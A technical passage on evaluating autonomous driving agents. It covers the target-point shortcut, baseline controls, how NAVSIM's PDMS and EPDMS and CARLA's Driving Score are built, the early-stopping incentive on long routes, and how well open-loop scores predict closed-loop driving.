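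Simulators can also hide slow computation. By default, the CARLA Leaderboard waits for a command from an agent connected through the robotics software ROS before it moves to the next time step. Real traffic keeps moving, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. An evaluator can measure every agent's computing time on the same hardware, or let the simulation continue with the previous command until a new one arrives. Running out of memory can also distort scores. When Jaeger and colleagues submitted the published code of an agent called LAV to an earlier version of the leaderboard, it scored 25 instead of the reported 62. The program ran out of graphics memory partway through, and the leaderboard gave it zero for the remaining routes without reporting a crash.

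### The target-point shortcut

By 2023, several imitation-trained agents completed most of their CARLA routes. This was surprising because steering errors compound on long routes, and the developers had not trained these agents on shifted camera views, a common way to teach recovery. Jaeger and colleagues traced much of the agents' success to the route description, which gave them the position of the next target point in the centre of the lane. These points were about 30 metres apart on average.

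To test this explanation, they trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". They did the same with AIM, a simpler agent without lidar. They tested the agents in towns absent from the training data and averaged each result over three training runs.

| Agent | Route hint | Route completed (%) | Route deviations per km | Driving Score |
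|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Command | 56 | 0.86 | 32 |
| TransFuser | Target point | 84 | 0.00 | 39 |
| AIM | Command | 50 | 0.96 | 27 |
| AIM | Target point | 86 | 0.00 | 26 |

With target points, both agents completed far more of their routes and never strayed far from them. But AIM's Driving Score hardly changed, so an evaluator looking only at that score would have missed the effect.

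The researchers then forced the car out of its lane. The agents with target points planned a path straight towards the nearest one, which brought them back to the lane centre. When the researchers put the car on the pavement, the TransFuser version with only commands got stuck there. Steering towards the target point had become a shortcut that corrected errors at regular intervals, even if the agent had not learned to find its way back using its sensors.

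The shortcut fails when the next point is far away and the road bends. A car 15 metres before a right-angle corner, driving straight towards a point 15 metres beyond it, would be 7.5 metres from the intended path when halfway there. If both distances were 2 metres, it would be 1 metre off. In CARLA, TransFuser and another agent, TCP, cut turns this way and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also produces a map of the road around it, and in one of these cases the map was largely correct but the planned path did not follow it.

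Ordinary driving doesn't easily reveal the shortcut. TransFuser++ steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, and the expert did so 93% of the time, because the correct route also passes through the points. An evaluator has to change the target points to find out how much the agent depends on them. Moving a point half a metre sideways, for instance, should hardly affect an agent that follows the lane markings, but an agent that steers for the point will move with it. The evaluator can also space the points further apart, or remove them if the agent accepts commands alone, and none of these tests requires access to the agent's network.

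A poor result after such a change may only mean that the agent has never encountered points in those positions. *Comfortably Stuck* provides evidence of this on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. On a smaller development set, choosing target points the same way as in training raised UniAD's Driving Score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. Bench2Drive also takes the command from the same place on the route as the target point, so choosing a different point can change the command too. It is safer to start with small shifts, keep the command fixed and check that the new positions are within the range used in training.

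The problem persists in later agents. Nguyen and colleagues report that TransFuser++ still produced unusable plans when a point was far away or behind the car in a roundabout, and steered aggressively towards points in a neighbouring lane despite the traffic there. Changing how the network received the points, and giving it three instead of one, raised the score on the long routes from 34.1 to 42.1. But the car also left its route more often, since it no longer turned back sharply towards the points after a mistake, a habit that had masked its weakness at recovering. CARLA now warns developers that points may be hundreds of metres apart and should not be an agent's main way of navigating.

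### Four controls to run beside every agent

A score is easier to interpret when the evaluator also knows how simple or privileged drivers score through the same interface. The simplest of these drivers keeps the car's current speed and heading, so its score shows how much of the test requires no decisions. On NAVSIM's unselected training and validation recordings, it scored 78.7 out of 100, and the human driver scored 90.9. Dauner and colleagues then removed scenes in which the simple driver scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. In the remaining training scenes, the simple driver averaged 22.4 and the human 94.9. The selection made the test more demanding, but it also accounts for part of the large gap, so evaluators should report the simple driver's score on the full set as well.

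A network without cameras or lidar shows how far an agent can get using only its own motion and the route command. On NAVSIM's selected test scenes, such a network scored 65.6, while driving at constant speed scored 20.6 and agents with sensors scored about 84. The 18-point gap between the network and the agents with sensors suggests that sensors matter more here than they did on nuScenes. On Bench2Drive, the blind network from Zhai and colleagues had a Driving Score of 18 but completed no route without an infraction, so a score well above zero can mean very little.

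A rule-based planner with privileged information shows whether the test is passable. PDM-Lite, which receives the exact positions and speeds of other road users, scored 97 on Bench2Drive, while TransFuser++ scored 84. PDM-Lite's score shows that the routes are drivable, so an agent's failures there can't be blamed on impossible traffic. The two agents also plan differently, so the gap between them can't all be attributed to perception. A rule-based planner with ordinary sensors would be a fairer competitor, and an evaluator with enough time could run both rule-based planners.

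The recorded human driver is most useful for finding faults in the test itself. Dauner and colleagues tried to add a red-light check to the NAVSIM score but left it out because errors in the light data frequently made the human appear to run red lights. Some of the human's apparent collisions also came from badly placed boxes around other objects. If the evaluator sends the human's path through the same controller as the agents' paths, a crash may also reveal a problem with the controller. The recording works as a control only in non-reactive simulation, because it can't respond to other traffic.

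### Can any interface be neutral?

Every interface favours some designs. NAVSIM requires a path, so a network that outputs only a steering angle cannot be tested without an extra component. A left, straight or right command is of little use to an agent built to follow detailed spoken directions. Adapting an agent to a shared interface can also change the agent. To run UniAD in NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues replaced its image-processing network, changed the length of its input and output, and retrained it on 96 graphics processors for three days. The adapted version may not represent UniAD at its best.

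These objections are correct, but evaluators can still compare agents by varying the interface and reporting whether the ranking changes. If one agent stays ahead with two controllers, two planning rates and different spacing of the route points, the interface probably doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, each agent is better under particular conditions. This can take a lot of work, since three sensor sets, two controllers and two planning rates already make 12 combinations, and new sensors usually require retraining. Changing the controller or the route points takes much less work and is a sensible place to start.

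Even then, the effect of an interface may depend on the roads. Jaeger and colleagues compared two versions of TransFuser++, one that output timed waypoints and one that output a path and a speed. The two versions scored 70 and 69 respectively on public routes, but 62 and 53 on the leaderboard's secret routes. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they could not investigate it because the routes were secret.

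## Turning driving behaviour into a safety score

After the agents have driven the same scenes with the same equipment, the evaluator has a record of where each car went and what it hit or nearly hit. To turn this record into a score, the evaluator has to decide what to count and how to combine the counts, and these choices can change how the agents rank.

### Collisions and fault

Simulation software can easily detect a collision by putting a box around every road user and checking at each time step whether the ego vehicle's box overlaps another. Assigning fault is harder because NAVSIM's traffic doesn't react, so if an agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Dauner and colleagues therefore count a collision as at-fault only if it is with something stationary, at the front of the ego vehicle, or at its side while the vehicle is in an intersection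 or across more than one lane. The resulting subscore, NC ("no at-fault collision"), is 1 if there are no such collisions, ½ if there is one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.

These rules depend on geometry and ignore right of way. If an agent brakes hard for no reason and another car hits it from behind, its NC is still 1. If a car swerves across the agent's path and the agent's front hits it, NC is 0, although the other driver might well be at fault. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge the problem with rear-end collisions and say they want to improve the fault rules. CARLA's published criteria have no fault rule for collisions. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe one failure in which a pedestrian walked into their agent's car while it was standing still after a crash.

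NC and Driving Score also don't measure how hard the impact was, so touching a parked car at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 50 km/h. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* criticises existing metrics for giving no way to compare the severity of failures. An evaluator can partly fix this by recording the speed at impact, since a car at 40 km/h has 16 times the kinetic energy of one at 10 km/h.

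### Near misses

Good agents seldom crash in tests, so evaluators also count near misses, often using time-to-collision (TTC). When one car approaches another in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds. If an agent is travelling at 15 metres per second, 8 metres behind a car travelling at 5 metres per second, its TTC is 0.8 seconds.

Ten times per simulated second, NAVSIM projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading, in steps of 0.3 seconds, and checks for collisions. The time-to-collision (TTC) subscore is 1 (pass) if the time to collision always stays above 0.9 seconds, and 0 (fail) otherwise. In the example, the agent fails with a gap of 8 metres and passes with 10.

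The check misses some dangerous driving. If one car follows 3 metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the follower passes the check, although it could hardly avoid a crash if the leader braked hard. The check can also raise false alarms. On a bend, the straight projection may run into a car in the next lane that the agent would not have hit. Human drivers failed the TTC check in 2.1% of NAVSIM's unselected training and validation scenes, which come from ordinary driving. Some of these failures may be errors in the data, but near misses by this definition are clearly much more common than crashes.

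Near misses are easier to measure than crashes, but they are only a stand-in for them. Counting near misses works if the agents that have more of them also crash more, which is plausible when both result from late braking. It fails when crashes have another cause. An agent with fast reactions might pass close to other cars thousands of times without touching one. Another might keep generous gaps but fail to recognise an overturned lorry and drive into it, without ever having had a near miss. The relation between near misses and crashes among human drivers may not hold for either agent.

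### Road edges, red lights, progress and comfort

NAVSIM's drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 if any corner of the ego vehicle's box leaves the mapped lanes, intersections and parking areas, and 1 otherwise. Human drivers failed this check in 3% of the unselected scenes, partly because the box is larger than the actual car. The oncoming lane is part of the drivable area, so a car on the wrong side of the road passes. CARLA's only penalty for leaving the road is that the off-road distance doesn't count towards completing the route. A car that drove 10 metres along the pavement without hitting anyone would score zero for that scene in NAVSIM but lose just 0.1% of a 10-kilometre route in CARLA.

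A red-light check records whether the car entered an intersection against the signal. CARLA gives the same penalty to a car that enters just after the light turns red and one that drives through at full speed much later. PDMS has no red-light check because the light data is faulty, and it also has no stop-sign check.

CARLA measures progress by route completion, while NAVSIM's measure, ego progress (EP), compares the agent's progress with that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the exact positions of everything in the scene. PDM-Closed searches for the path that goes furthest without colliding or leaving the road. If that path is 40 metres long and the agent covers 30 metres, EP is 0.75. Human drivers averaged 0.875 on the test scenes, so an agent that imitated them perfectly would not get full marks. EP also falls by the same amount whether an agent slows down because children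 are playing near the kerb or for no reason.

The comfort subscore (C) is 1 if acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within limits derived from human driving, and 0 otherwise. In the original NAVSIM comparison, every agent scored at least 99.8 out of 100, including the one that always kept its speed and heading, so the check hardly distinguished between agents. The check also covers only one plan at a time, so a car that kept switching between two smooth plans could jolt its passengers and still pass.

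### PDMS and its extension

The Predictive Driver Model Score combines these five subscores for each scene:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

An at-fault collision with a road user, or one corner of the car off the road, makes the score for that scene zero, however well the car drives otherwise. The three subscores in the fraction can compensate for each other. The final result is the average over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100.

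Suppose two agents avoid collisions and stay on the road. The first drives cautiously, with $TTC = 1$, $C = 1$ and $EP = 0.6$, and scores $(5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83$. The second drives fast and makes full progress but fails the TTC check, so it scores $(0 + 2 + 5)/12 = 0.58$. The order of these two seems sensible, but an agent that doesn't move at all also gets $(5 + 2 + 0)/12 = 0.58$, because making no progress lowers the score by as much as failing the TTC check.

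Averaging over scenes also weakens the penalty for crashing. An agent that crashes in one scene out of 100 and is perfect in the others scores 99, while an agent that never crashes but has an EP of 0.97 in every scene scores 98.75. Progress can't make up for a crash in the same scene, but averaging lets greater progress in other scenes make up for it. One crash per 100 four-second scenes would be about one every seven minutes, though NAVSIM's test scenes are harder than ordinary driving.

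*Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which presents an agent trained partly on NAVSIM's subscores, argues that they leave out important parts of driving and can lead to unsafe behaviour. It added checks for traffic lights, lane keeping and a broader form of comfort. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) built on this work in the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = f_{NC}\, f_{DAC}\, f_{DDC}\, f_{TLC} \times \frac{5f_{TTC} + 5f_{EP} + 2f_{LK} + 2f_{HC} + 2f_{EC}}{16}$$

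Driving direction compliance (DDC) measures how far the car travels against oncoming traffic, and traffic light compliance (TLC) measures whether it obeys the signals. Another metric covers lane keeping (LK). Two new checks replace the old comfort check. History comfort (HC) includes the car's motion just before the plan, and extended comfort (EC) compares successive plans.

Each $f$ is the agent's subscore, except that $f$ is 1 if the human driver scored 0 on the same check in the same scene. *SafeDrive* (2026), which describes a planner designed around detailed safety checks, explains that PDMS penalised agents even where the human had broken the same rule. Under this exemption, if the human pulled into the oncoming lane to get around a parked van, as in the earlier example, the agent can do the same without losing points for driving direction. The exemption also limits the harm from faulty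 traffic-light data. If the data wrongly show the human running a red light, the agent passes that check whatever it does.

But the exemption doesn't depend on how badly the agent broke the rule. If the human's detour counts as a full violation, an agent that stays in the oncoming lane long after passing the van is exempt too, unless it fails another check. *EPDMS metrics*, the Autoware Foundation's documentation for an open-source driving system, sets the threshold for a human score of zero at one billionth, so a partial violation by the human, scored ½, would bring no exemption.

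PDMS and EPDMS can also rank agents differently. Progress makes up 42% of the fraction in PDMS but only 31% in EPDMS. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collects published results in which the planner DriveSuprim beats SafeDrive on PDMS, 93.5 to 91.6, but trails it on EPDMS, 87.1 to 87.5, a gap too small to mean much.

### Driving Score and the advantage of stopping early

CARLA's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty factor $p_j$ for every infraction, where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$:

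$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

The middle column of the table shows the factors in the formula from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, and the last column is for the formula that replaced it in 2025.

| Infraction | Factor $p$ (2.0) | Coefficient $c$ (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
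| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Being stuck in a scenario for 4 minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the factors can have odd results. Under version 2.0, running two red lights leaves 49% of the score, while hitting a pedestrian leaves 50%.

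Suppose an agent completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light. It scores $100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$. If it had stopped halfway, before either infraction, it would have scored 50. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that this is a general problem on long routes. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometres, $x$ the fraction that the agent completes, and $I$ the factor by which its infractions typically reduce the score per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

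$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

The first part of this formula grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty factor shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, regardless of the route's length. They estimated $I = 0.43$ for their agent, a version of TransFuser++, so its best strategy was to stop after 1.18 km of a route of about 10.3 km. On routes of that length, stopping early raises the score of any agent with $I$ below 0.907. An agent whose only fault was hitting a vehicle every 5 km would fall just below this limit.

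They tested this by making the car stop after 1 to 1.5 km, using the same network. Its average Driving Score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while its route completion fell from 69% to 11%. No submission they compared on the secret test had completed more than 18.1% of the route distance, and they concluded that all good submissions stopped early in some way, whether on purpose or not. Low completion alone can't show intent, since an agent that gets stuck also stops early, but the CARLA team has since confirmed that participants had worked out the strategy.

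Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by $I$ itself, the penalty per kilometre, so that an agent with a steady rate of infractions always gains by driving further. With this change and harsher penalty factors to keep the scores in a similar range, their agent scored 4.94 when it kept driving and 2.27 when it stopped. In the example of the collision and the red light, the new formula with the original penalty factors would give 92 for completing a 10-kilometre route and 50 for stopping halfway, since $0.42^{1/10}$ is about 0.92. But on a route shorter than about 1.25 km, stopping halfway would still score higher.

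CARLA chose a different repair. In March 2025 it introduced version 2.1 of the leaderboard, in which the penalty is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

The agent with one collision and one red light now scores $100/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 47.6$, so stopping halfway for 50 points would still be better on that route. The formula does remove the general incentive to stop early. If infractions add a steady amount $s$ to the sum per kilometre, the score after a fraction $x$ of an $L$-kilometre route is about $100x/(1 + sxL)$. Driving further then always raises the score, though the gain can be small. With $s = 1$ on a 10-kilometre route, an agent scores 8.3 after half the route and 9.1 at the end. An agent that can recognise a difficult stretch ahead may still gain by stopping before it, so CARLA's announcement that the early-stopping strategy would "no longer be valid" goes slightly too far.

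CARLA also warns against comparing scores between the two versions. An agent that completes its route but hits five vehicles scores 7.8 under version 2.0 and 22.2 under version 2.1.

### Two scores for the same agent

Even with a fixed list of infractions, a planner's score can depend on the scoring convention. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports two Driving Scores for the planner Hydra-NeXt on Bench2Drive, 65.89 and 73.86. The lower score follows CARLA's convention, which penalizes driving too slowly as an infraction. The higher score follows Bench2Drive's own convention, which reports speed separately as "Efficiency" and allows more time to finish the route.

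Other agents gain by very different amounts. The table combines that study's published figures with those from Zimmerlin and colleagues, whose scores for UniAD and VAD match the study's figures for the Bench2Drive convention.

| Agent | Slow driving lowers the score | Speed reported separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 |
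| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

Hydra-MDP is about 10 points ahead of DriveAdapter under CARLA's convention and 4 points behind under Bench2Drive's. VAD and UniAD also change places. A Driving Score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used. The table can't show exactly how much the speed penalty matters, because some of these differences may come from the longer time limit or from other changes between published runs.

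There are good arguments both for including speed in the score and for reporting it separately. A car that drives very slowly on a fast road is a nuisance and can be a hazard, so its score should reflect this. But CARLA applies the speed penalty after every quarter of the route, and under version 2.0 this can leave as little as $0.7^4 = 24\%$ of the score, about the same as hitting two pedestrians (25%). Zimmerlin and colleagues left the speed check out of their own tests on short routes because they considered it unsuitable there. Reporting speed separately avoids both problems, as long as readers look at both numbers.

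### Who chooses the weights

Benchmark designers choose the weights, often by adopting earlier ones. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 in PDMS come from the PDM-Closed planner, which used them to choose among its own candidate paths, and from a 2023 planning competition. Dauner and colleagues call them reasonable and report that the top three places in their 2024 competition stayed the same when they gave the subscores equal weight. This supports the ranking of those three entries, but it isn't evidence that the weights match what passengers or pedestrians care about. Fixed weights also can't reflect any differences in how people judge the same manoeuvre in different situations.

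A metric's effect on the overall score depends on how it is scaled as well as on its weight. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a CARLA-based test with deliberately dangerous scenarios, takes a weighted average of ten metrics. Collision rate has a weight of 0.495, while running red lights, running stop signs and distance driven off the road have 0.099 each. Each metric is divided by a maximum value before it is weighted, and the maximum for off-road distance is 50 metres. One agent drove an average of 3.1 metres off the road per scenario, which lowered its overall score by only 0.006. With a maximum of 5 metres and the same weight, the reduction would have been ten times as large.

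### Multiplying, averaging and ranking in strict order

The main weakness of averaging is that it can hide frequent collisions. The same SafeBench agent had a collision rate of 0.829, yet its overall score was 0.499 out of a possible 1. The collision term contributed only about 0.085 of this, and the rest came from things like obeying traffic lights, following the route and accelerating gently. Even with a collision in every scenario, the agent would have scored about 0.41. Xu and colleagues selected scenarios that were likely to cause collisions, so the collision rate is a poor guide to normal driving.

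Multiplication prevents this kind of compensation. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains for PDMS and EPDMS, failing one of the multiplied checks gives a score of zero, while the added ones allow trade-offs, for example between comfort and progress. The drawback is that the score can't fall below zero, so an agent that has put one corner over the edge of the road gets the same score whether or not it also hits a cyclist in the same scene.

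An evaluator can also rank the rules in strict order. It first compares agents on at-fault collisions. If they tie, it compares them on leaving the road, then, if they still tie, on running red lights, and so on down to comfort. Better comfort or progress then can't make up for a collision, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many red-light violations equal one crash.

The choice of scoring method can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose three agents drive 100 scenes, always pass the time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort checks, and never leave the road. "Average" here gives equal weight to progress and the share of scenes without a collision.

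| Agent | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Progress | PDMS | Average | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 83.3 | 80 | 1st |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 93.9 | 94 | 2nd |
| C | 8 | 1.00 | 92.0 | 96 | 3rd |

PDMS puts B first, averaging puts C first, and a strict order puts A first.

A strict order, which compares agents on at-fault collisions before anything else, has two serious problems. It would rank a car that never moves above every car that has had an at-fault collision. It also lets tiny differences decide the ranking. If one agent has three collisions in 10,000 scenes and another has four, the difference is probably due to chance, but the first agent ranks higher however badly it does on everything else. An evaluator can reduce both problems by requiring a minimum amount of progress and treating agents as tied on collisions when their rates are too close to distinguish.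 These limits are also value judgements, but they are easier to debate than a weight of 5 out of 12, because people can say whether they would accept a given collision rate.

### Reporting the components

Since no method of combining metrics suits everyone, the evaluator should publish the components beside the total. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* recommends this for NAVSIM. In its data, DriveSuprim has a higher PDMS than SafeDrive because it makes more progress (an EP of 91.3 against 84.3). But it scores 98.6 on the collision check against SafeDrive's 99.5, which means it loses nearly three times as many points. Someone choosing a planner for a school bus might reasonably prefer SafeDrive despite its lower total.

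The score's components are most useful when reported as counts, together with the distance driven. Readers can apply their own weights, or a later version of the formula, to "two vehicle collisions and five red lights run in 300 km", but not to a Driving Score of 42. The counts should separate collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and objects, and include collisions that weren't the agent's fault under the benchmark's rules. The evaluator should also state how slow driving affects the score and how many routes the agent failed to finish.

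Scores also vary by chance. When Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times with different random starting values, its PDMS ranged from 83.3 to 84.4, so a lead of half a point on NAVSIM is weak evidence that one model is better. On Bench2Drive, repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points. Zimmerlin and colleagues found differences of more than 1 point between identical submissions to the CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, where their best score was 5.6.

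## Choosing between recorded, partly simulated and interactive tests

An agent's score also depends on whether it is tested on real recordings, in a simulator where other cars react to it, or in something in between. More interactive tests expose more kinds of mistake, but they take more computing and usually replace real camera images with artificial ones.

| Test | What the agent sees | Who reacts to it | What the test can't show |
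|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real images along the human's path | Nobody | Consequences of the agent's own mistakes |
| NAVSIM | Real images at one moment | Nobody | Recovery, or anything after 4 seconds |
| NAVSIM v2 | Real images, then artificial ones from nearby positions | Vehicles, by a simple rule | Mistakes that build up over a long drive |
| DriveE2E | Simulated images of real intersections | Nobody | Other drivers' responses |
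| nuPlan | Exact positions and a map | Nobody, or vehicles by a simple rule | Errors in perception |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated images | Simulated traffic | Mistakes in reading real images |

### Recordings and single plans

Tests on recorded data are the easiest to run because the agent only has to produce a plan for each frame, and many computers can work on different frames at once. But they can't show whether an agent would recover from pulling out too late around a parked van, because the agent only sees the road from where the human drove.

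NAVSIM keeps the real images and adds a short simulation. The agent plans the next four seconds using sensor data from the present and up to 1.5 seconds before it. A standard controller then drives a simple model of the car along this plan on a top-down map, among traffic that repeats its recorded movements. NAVSIM can detect that a plan hits the oncoming car, which displacement error can't, and it still needs only one plan per scene. Dauner and colleagues also note that repeated tests of a deterministic agent give identical scores.

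The fixed four-second plan penalises agents that rely on frequent corrections. It can also be too lenient, since a slow drift towards the kerb may not matter before the test ends. Replayed traffic can also hide the effects of aggressive driving. If the agent cuts in just ahead of another car, that car carries on as recorded, although a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve into someone else. Dauner and colleagues therefore urge developers to use a simulator such as CARLA as well.

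### Starting again from a slightly wrong position

NAVSIM v2 tests recovery without a full interactive simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) describes the test's two stages. The first works like the original NAVSIM, except that other vehicles adjust their speed to the agent's car. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

In the second stage, the agent plans again from several positions near the one the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions lie up to 2 metres to either side, at half-metre intervals, and 5 metres apart along the road. No camera recorded the view from these positions, so the researchers created the images in advance with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to real photographs. A computer can then draw the scene from a new viewpoint.

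The starting positions closest to where the agent's own plan ended count most. If position $i$ is at distance $d_i$ from that point and the agent scores $s_2^i$ when it starts there, the combined score is

$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score and $\sigma^2$ is normally 0.1. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in the first stage and its plan ends 0.1 metres from one starting position and 0.4 metres from another. If distances are in metres, the weights are 0.95 and 0.45. If the agent then drives perfectly from the nearer position but crashes from the other, its second-stage score is $0.95/(0.95+0.45) = 0.68$, and its combined score is 0.61. The 5-metre spacing is a weakness here, because a plan that ends midway between two rows is followed by a test from about 2.5 metres away.

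Artificial images could make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to recovery. To check this, Cao and colleagues tested a camera-only version of TransFuser. Its driving score was 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions and 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions. The accuracy of its map of the surroundings fell from 46.0 to 37.6 with artificial images, but hardly changed further at the shifted positions. This suggests that the shifted positions caused most of the drop in driving score, at least for this agent.

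Each scene requires 13 plans on average, compared with 80 for eight seconds of driving in nuPlan. Preparing the artificial images takes one to two hours per scene but only has to be done once. Cao and colleagues removed starting positions that already broke a rule, such as those with a wheel off the road, so the test can't show how an agent gets out of serious trouble. Another limit is that the other vehicles keep strictly to the centre of their lanes.

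Evaluators should check that a published "NAVSIM v2" score includes both stages. In March 2026, PDM-Closed, using exact positions, had the highest EPDMS on the official two-stage leaderboard, at 56.6. The best agent without exact positions came next, at 54.5. SafeDrive's published 87.5 is so much higher that it probably comes from a single-stage test.

### Rebuilding real places in a simulator

An evaluator can also rebuild a real place in a simulator and let the agent drive there continuously. *DriveE2E* does this for 15 intersections in Beijing, using traffic filmed for over 100 hours by cameras on high poles. Software turned the footage into tracks of individual road users. *DriveE2E* models the roads, buildings and traffic lights in CARLA and replaces one recorded vehicle with the agent in each of 800 selected scenes. The high cameras record road users that a car's own sensors might have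 missed behind a lorry, and who can come into view if the agent takes a different line from the original driver.

The other vehicles follow their recorded tracks even if the agent is in the way. The researchers chose this because simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow, and existing driver models can behave erratically at busy intersections. They also discarded scenes whose tracks were incomplete or broke traffic rules. This removes faulty data but may also remove drivers who jump red lights, and a safety test should include some of those.

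*DriveE2E* still uses computer graphics for its camera images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tries to make the images more realistic by combining CARLA with Gaussian splatting. It rebuilds a 450-metre residential street in Munich, including the parked cars, and compares a research vehicle's real drive there with two simulations, one using CARLA's own images and the other using splatted images. A single street with a 30 km/h limit is a reasonable first check, but an evaluator would need to test many more places before relying on such a simulator.

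### Fully interactive tests

nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. A planner receives the exact positions of other road users and a map, and usually makes a new plan ten times per second for 15 seconds, or 150 plans per scene. The evaluator can have the other vehicles replay their recordings or react. Because nuPlan doesn't simulate cameras, it can't test an agent that drives from images.

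An interactive simulator can also be an easy test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) shows that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough to beat several learned planners on Val14, a popular set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed, a planner that works this way, scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on interPlan, a set of modified nuPlan scenes that more often require the planner to deal with other road users.

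Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, so it can test agents that use cameras. Its 220 routes cover 44 kinds of traffic situation, and the camera images and other vehicles respond to what the agent does. Testing one agent takes hours. Designers wrote the situations by hand, and every image is computer-generated. A high score shows an agent can drive well in CARLA, but the same design might still have trouble with low sun or a dirty lens on a real camera.

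### Whether NAVSIM predicts interactive driving

If NAVSIM ranked agents in the same order as an interactive test, developers could often skip the slower test. Dauner and colleagues checked this with 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. They used NAVSIM's score, PDMS, to rate each planner's first plan in 396 scenes, then had the planner drive in nuPlan for 15 seconds. PDMS predicted the nuPlan closed-loop score better than a measure based on displacement error did, both overall and within each of five families of planners. The paper charts these correlations but doesn't print their values.

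The agreement was stronger when the closed-loop drive lasted only 4 seconds. Dauner and colleagues found that collision and time-to-collision (TTC) checks were harder to predict over 15 seconds than progress, comfort or staying on the road. A four-second plan gives little information about a crash ten seconds later.

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 83 planners and eight-second drives. Scores based on a single plan had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop scores, and scores from the two-stage test had a correlation of 0.89, so they accounted for about 70% and 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. Displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores.

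These results are encouraging, but the comparisons were favourable to NAVSIM. PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and checks the same things, so the two should agree to some extent. The planners also ranged from one that just held its speed to PDM-Closed, and a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation. All the planners received exact positions, so the studies can't show how well NAVSIM predicts the driving of agents that use cameras. Cao and colleagues also say they haven't shown a link with driving on real roads.

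### What eight published agents show

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares NAVSIM with a simulator that has different roads, images and traffic. The study collected published results for 15 agents, eight of which had both a PDMS on NAVSIM and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive. Ranks are in brackets.

| Agent | PDMS | Driving Score | Rank difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
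| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ agents and rank differences $d_i$, none of them tied, it is

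$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} = 0.905$$

which matches the study's figure of 0.90. The two tests put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of agents in the same order. The share of Bench2Drive routes completed without an infraction gives the same ranking as Driving Score, so its correlation with PDMS is also 0.90.

Among the parts of PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with Driving Score, at 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for TTC and 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. All eight agents scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision check, so its low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less than progress. It also depends heavily on one agent, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came fifth on Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67.

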